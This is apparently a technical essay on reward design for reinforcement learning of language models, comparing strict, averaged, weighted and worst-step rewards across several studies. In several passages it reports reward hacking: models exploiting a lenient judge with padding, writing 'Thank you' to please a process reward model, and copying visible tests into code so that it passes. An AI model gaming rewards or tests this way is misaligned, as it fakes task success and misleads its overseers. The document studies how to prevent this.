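The main objection to strict rewards is that one wrong verdict can reduce a good response's reward to zero. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently. A perfect response gets ten correct verdicts with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.599$, so about 40% of perfect responses get at least one wrong verdict. These responses score 0 under an all-or-nothing reward, but usually 0.9 under an average reward.

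Ten criteria is a realistic number, since the AdvancedIF conversations that test instructions from the system prompt average 9.8. Yet the strict reward did best there. One reason may be that wrong verdicts under a strict rule mostly create ties and seldom reverse the order of two responses, such as a perfect one and one that misses a single criterion.

| Result of the comparison | Average | All-or-nothing |
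|---|---|---|
| Perfect response scores higher | 70% | 58% |
| Tie | 23% | 41% |
| Flawed response scores higher | 7% | 1% |

The flawed response earns the all-or-nothing reward only if the judge wrongly passes the missed criterion and makes no other mistake, which happens about 3% of the time ($0.05 \times 0.95^9$). Under the average, wrongly failing the perfect response on one criterion is enough to tie it with the flawed one, and wrongly failing it on two is enough to put it behind.

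A wrong verdict does much less harm under the average when the other responses are poor. Suppose a GRPO group has four perfect responses, one of which is wrongly marked as failing one criterion, and four that meet only half the criteria. The misjudged response scores 0.9 under the average, and its advantage is +0.68. Under the all-or-nothing reward it scores 0, the same as the poor responses, and its advantage is −0.77, so training makes a perfect response less likely.

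But averaging gives no protection against the judge's errors if all eight responses are perfect and three of them get one wrong verdict each. The group then has only two reward levels, so the average and the strict rule produce the same advantages after division by the standard deviation. A trainer who chooses the average to soften the judge's errors would also have to drop that division or skip groups whose rewards barely differ.

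Grouping the criteria is another way to limit the damage from wrong verdicts. With four groups and a 5% error rate per verdict, only 19% of perfect responses would get at least one wrong verdict, and each error would remove one group's credit. But a verdict on a whole group is harder to get right, so its error rate is probably higher. In the car accident example, an error on the possible causes would remove half the reward.

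Real judging errors are also neither rare nor random. On HealthBench's physician criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with individual physicians, where 1 would be perfect, and the average physician scored only 0.65. During training, a model can learn to exploit a judge that is too lenient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the training judge's family. On 27.5% of all the physician criteria, that judge passed the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the weighted sum, the share was about 45%.

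Wrong passes of this kind strengthen the case for a strict rule. Under a weighted sum, each one adds to the reward, so a model can score higher with padding that only looks as if it meets a criterion. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a wrong pass raises the reward only if the response also passes every other criterion. Wrong failures weaken the case, especially when the judge always marks the same criterion as failed, as with the options that a shop's software never recognises. Before choosing a strict reward, a developer would therefore need to know separately how often the judge fails good responses and how often it passes bad ones.

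## Rewards set by the worst objective or the worst reasoning step

The bottleneck rewards described so far depend on the requirement that a single result meets least well, such as the colour of a pair of shoes. A reward can also depend on the objective on which a model does worst on average during training, or on the worst step in a chain of reasoning. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

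Suppose a model solves maths problems and its answers should be both correct and short. Each answer scores 1 or 0 on each requirement, and each step of the working scores 1 if valid and 0 if not.

| What the model does | Lowest requirement score in an answer, averaged over answers | Lower of the two average requirement scores | Lowest step score in an answer, averaged over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
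| Half its answers are correct but long, the other half short but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every answer is correct and short but contains an invalid step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every answer is correct and valid throughout, but long | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row repeats the earlier difference between the expected minimum and the minimum of the expected scores. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the second row. The task was to find the combined length of four 45-inch remoras, a kind of fish, as a percentage of the length of a 300-foot whale. The remoras measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 5%. A model trained only on final answers added the remoras' length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315, got 4.76% and rounded it to 5%, which earned the full reward.

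### Training for accuracy, conciseness and clarity

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied the second sense of "worst". They trained three small Qwen models to solve maths problems correctly, in few tokens and with clear reasoning. Simple automatic checks scored each response 1 or 0 on each of these three objectives. Training often improved performance on some objectives while worsening it on others, which they call cross-objective interference.

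Most of the rules they compared are weighted sums. Linear weighting keeps three equal weights fixed. Dynamic weighting and GradNorm adjust the weights according to the gradients of the separate objectives, which are the directions in which each objective would change the model. PAMA looks for weights that improve all the objectives at once. The Lagrangian rule gives accuracy a weight of 1 and the other two objectives a weight of 0 at first. It then raises the weight $\lambda_k$ of objective $k$ for as long as its average score $\bar r_k$ is below 0.9:

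$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + 0.01\,(0.9 - \bar r_k)\big)$$

Only the Chebyshev rule scores each response by its worst objective. When each objective is scored 1 or 0 and weighted about 1/3, a response earns 0 if it meets all three objectives and about −1/3 otherwise, so the rule is practically an all-or-nothing reward here.

| Rule | Accuracy | Conciseness and clarity |
|---|---|---|
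| Linear weighting, dynamic weighting, GradNorm | Fell early | Rose quickly |
| Lagrangian | Stayed high | Improved little |
| PAMA | Stayed high | Improved little or not at all |
| Chebyshev | Stayed high with GRPO, collapsed with REINFORCE | Collapsed with REINFORCE |

The table describes the two Qwen2.5 models, though some rules' problems were more pronounced on one than the other. The third model, Qwen3-1.7B, could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures.

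The Lagrangian rule's preference for accuracy may come partly from its settings. Each update adds at most 0.009 to a weight, so conciseness and clarity count for less than accuracy for at least the first 110 updates. The collapse of the Chebyshev rule may also have a technical cause. Its score is never above zero, and REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, doesn't normalise rewards within a group. Without some other baseline, training would make every failed response less likely and no response more likely.

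Lu and Jiang explain interference by covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For a small update of size $\eta$, they prove that the average score on objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta \cdot \text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where $r_m$ is a response's score on that objective and $s$ is its combined reward. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct but long and unclear, and the other half are short and clear but wrong. Under equal weights, the first kind earns 1/3 and the second 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the reward is then $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0) \times (1/3 - 2/3) = -0.083$, so accuracy falls while the average reward rises. The Chebyshev rule gives both kinds −1/3. The covariance is zero and accuracy is safe, but the model learns nothing until it produces a response that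 meets all three objectives.

They also found that the gradients of the three objectives mostly didn't oppose one another, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In that case, a small step along the gradients' weighted sum shouldn't make any objective worse. The drop in accuracy may come from updates too large for this to hold, or from differences between the training problems and the test problems on which they measured accuracy.

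The paper's own rule, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), is also a weighted sum. It tracks the covariance between each objective's score and the weight that the update gives to each response, and raises an objective's weight when this covariance falls below a target. On Qwen3-1.7B, CTWA reached the highest accuracy of all the rules, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy was slightly below the Lagrangian rule's late in training, but it did much better on the other two objectives. The target was 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two objectives, and the weight on accuracy grew far more than the other weights. A fixed sum with a larger weight on accuracy might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the comparison doesn't include one.

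### Shifting the weights during training

Two other methods move weight towards objectives that lag behind. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, start from what they call the bottleneck effect, in which a model's weakest metric limits its overall usefulness. They standardise each metric's rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and recompute the weights at regular intervals in one of two ways:

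$$\text{inverse: } w_j \propto \frac{1}{1 + \bar R_j + b_j} \qquad\qquad \text{delta: } w_j \propto e^{(\Delta \bar R_j + b_j)/\tau}$$

Here $\bar R_j$ is the average standardised reward on metric $j$ so far, $\Delta \bar R_j$ is its latest change, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. The bonus $b_j = \sqrt{2\ln t / n_j}$ is larger for metrics that the algorithm has sampled less often, where $t$ counts training steps and $n_j$ counts samples of metric $j$. (A designer can also multiply in fixed priorities, which were all equal in the experiments.)

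Only the inverse rule gives more weight to weak metrics. Two metrics with denominators of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The delta rule gives more weight to whichever metric is improving fastest, so a metric that is low and not improving loses weight. Chen and colleagues intend the bonus to draw attention to rarely sampled metrics, but in the inverse rule's denominator it lowers the weight of those metrics. Because the method standardises each metric separately, a "weak" metric is one that is low compared with a sample of its own scores, and it may not have the lowest absolute score.

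Chen and colleagues tested the method on question answering with citations, measuring fluency, correctness and citation quality. The table compares equal weights with the inverse rule on the average of these three metrics and on the metric that was lowest under equal weights.

| Model and question set | Lowest metric | Equal weights | Inverse rule | Average, equal weights | Average, inverse rule |
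|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ASQA | Fluency | 40.6 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ELI5 | Correctness | 18.3 | 19.0 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | Fluency | 25.0 | 27.9 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 | Correctness | 18.1 | 18.7 | 36.5 | 36.9 |

The lowest metric rose in all four cases, but by less than a point in three. It gained more than the other two metrics in only two cases. This is weak evidence that shifting weight improves the weakest metric in particular.

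He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, base the weights on how much the rewards vary. Their method divides each reward's standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in the current batch by its mean $\mu_k$, and sets the weights in proportion to the result:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

(A tiny constant in the first denominator prevents division by zero.) The reasoning is that once a model has mastered an objective, nearly all its rollouts score the same on it, and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

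For a yes-or-no requirement that the model meets with probability $p$, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 0.33 at 90% success and 1 at 50%, so two such requirements would get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The weight keeps growing as success becomes rarer, but drops to zero if no rollout in the batch succeeds. This avoids a weakness of CompoWorld's rule, which gives the largest weight to criteria that no rollout meets. But a graded score that is mediocre in every rollout varies little, so the method gives it a low weight, as it would a requirement the model has already learned.

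He and colleagues tested this on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The correctness reward levelled off after about 30 steps, before the model had properly learned the format, so the method shifted weight to the format reward. The model then learned the format sooner than it did with fixed weights. Accuracy on BFCL rose from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, but only from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Combined with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the method added 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively.

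In a second test, on summarising Reddit posts, a model trained with GRPO scored 8.71 out of 10 for quality and 9.49 for conciseness. With the changing weights, the scores were 9.15 and 9.65. Quality, the weaker score, rose more, but it also had more room to improve, and both scores moved about a third of the remaining distance to 10. The changing weights added less than 3% to the training time, whereas the gradient-based dynamic weighting that Lu and Jiang also tested added between 159% and 189%.

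DRBO and SAW both use scores from many rollouts to set weights, then apply the same weighted sum to every rollout. With a fixed minimum or product, a low score on any one dimension limits the reward for that particular rollout. Suppose options are a shopping agent's weakest dimension on average, so they get a weight of 0.6, and attributes and price get 0.2 each. The badminton shoes from earlier, with scores of 0.75 on attributes, 0.5 on options and 1 on price, earn 0.65. A pair that is perfect except for exceeding the budget earns 0.8 and ranks higher. Under the product, the first pair earns 0.375 and the second earns 0 because its price score is 0. Changing the weights can teach the agent to pay more attention to options, but the agent still earns reward for good options when the price is wrong.

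### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

An outcome-level reward model gives one score to a complete response, while a process reward model scores every step (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. PURE, the method introduced in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), uses the minimum instead. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and the steps after it with 0.

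Their example is a nine-step solution to a problem about complex numbers. The model plans its approach in the first three steps and makes mistakes carrying it out in the other six.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the step | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
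| Return, minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Return, smoothed minimum | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Before the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the sum makes the planning steps more likely and the attempts to solve the problem less likely. The model can raise its reward by planning at length without solving anything. Each extra step with a score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, but it can't raise the minimum.

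PURE uses a smoothed minimum. It replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then adds these up in the usual way. Low scores get large weights, and as $T$ approaches zero only the worst one counts. The last row of the table uses $T = 1$, and there the first wrong step, step 5, gets the largest penalty. The experiments used $T = 0.1$, which is closer to the exact minimum.

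Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both kinds of return, using a process reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps. They also tried adding a reward for a correct final answer on a tenth of the problems.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% after 80 training steps |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
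| Correct final answer only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the extra reward for final answers. Training with the minimum score worked about as well as training with the reward for final answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps. The model trained with the combined reward scored highest, but its lead is less certain because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which it scored 82.5% and the other two trained models scored 60%.

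Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the score from the process reward model was still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The trained model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. Taking the minimum also contributes, because each further step can lower the reward but can't raise it, which favors very short responses. Adding the reward for final answers gave the trained model an incentive to finish the problem.

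The comparison leaves out the average of the step scores, which, like the minimum, stays within the range of the individual scores however many steps the model writes. Replacing a sum with a minimum removes the reward for length and also emphasizes the worst step. Some of the improvement, perhaps most, may therefore come from removing the reward for length.

### A limit on the worst stretch of reasoning

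Zimmer and colleagues study compensation between steps in distillation, where a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). A common method rewards the student for correct answers and subtracts a penalty for text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Because the method sums this penalty over the whole response, the student can offset a serious mistake with safe, conventional phrases elsewhere.

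They replace the penalty with a limit. The cost $C_t$ of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives it. At every point in the response, the average cost of the text so far must stay at or below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{T} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t \le d$$

A response that stays within the limit earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Crossing the limit earns −20, whatever the student writes afterwards. The best threshold was $d = -\ln(1/4)$, which requires the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the tokens so far to be at least 25%.

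The limit applies to the running average cost, not to the single worst token as the paper's title suggests. Zimmer and colleagues rejected a limit on single tokens because even good text contains some to which the teacher gives a low probability, for instance in spacing and formatting. With a running average, early text can make up for a later mistake, but later text can't make up for an early one. For example, with a threshold of 1, a two-token response with costs of 0 and 2 passes, while one with costs of 2 and 0 fails at the first token. After a hundred tokens with an average cost of 0.2, a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.005% raises the average only to about 0.3, far below the limit of 1.39 that worked best.

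A language model checked the reasoning of every answer for errors. The table shows the share of answers that were correct and free of reasoning errors. For the ordinary penalty, it shows the best result among five strengths.

| Student and test | Reward for correct answers only | With the ordinary penalty | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 27.5% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 12.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
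| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Symbolic | 64.4% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, programming | 1.8% | 34.0% | 34.2% |

In programming, the model rewarded for results alone learned to copy the tests its program had to pass, which were included in the prompts, into its answer. It passed 92.0% of the tasks, but almost none of its solutions were valid. Both the penalty and the limit prevented most of this behavior, and their scores differed by 0.2 points, or one task out of 500. In mathematics, the limit scored highest in all three settings, beating the best penalty by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For Llama, imitating the teacher's correct solutions reached 13.6%, only half a point less than the limit.

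The direct evidence that students compensate for bad steps is also limited. Zimmer and colleagues show that, with the ordinary penalty, more responses contain a stretch far above the limit. But they plot the weakest of the five penalties, which may have been too weak to keep the student close to the teacher. On GSM-Symbolic, every response from that student exceeded the limit used for testing. The teacher's lowest average log-probability is also only a rough guide to valid reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.23 across 60,000 responses. In the quarter of responses furthest from the teacher, 30.1% were correct and valid, compared with 59.6% in the closest quarter.

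### From reasoning steps to an agent's requirements

Summing step scores lets a reasoning model raise its reward by writing more safe steps. A shopping agent can't raise an average over requirements by adding easy ones, because the customer determines how many requirements an order has. The problem returns when the reward scores items the agent produces, such as tool calls or the claims in a research report. Summing the scores for claims encourages padding, and taking the minimum encourages the agent to make a single safe claim. A trainer who scores claims either way therefore also needs to reward the agent for covering the questions asked.

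The argument for scoring by the worst part applies to tasks with several requirements only if those requirements depend on one another, as the steps of a calculation do. A product's colour and price are separate requirements, so getting the colour wrong doesn't make the price wrong.

Lu and Jiang's covariance does carry over, because it applies to any reward that scores whole attempts, including sums, products and minimums. Before training, a developer can collect a few hundred rollouts and calculate, for each task, the covariance between each requirement's score and the planned reward. The calculation takes little compute. If the cheapest shoes usually lack cushioning and the reward weights price heavily, the covariance for cushioning may be negative, a sign that training will probably make cushioning worse.

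Scoring an agent by its worst action would often be a mistake. An agent that opens an unsuitable product, reads the description and goes back has lost only a little time, and penalizing it for that poor step would discourage it from exploring. A score that later steps can't raise suits actions that the agent can't undo, such as paying for an order or emailing the wrong customer.
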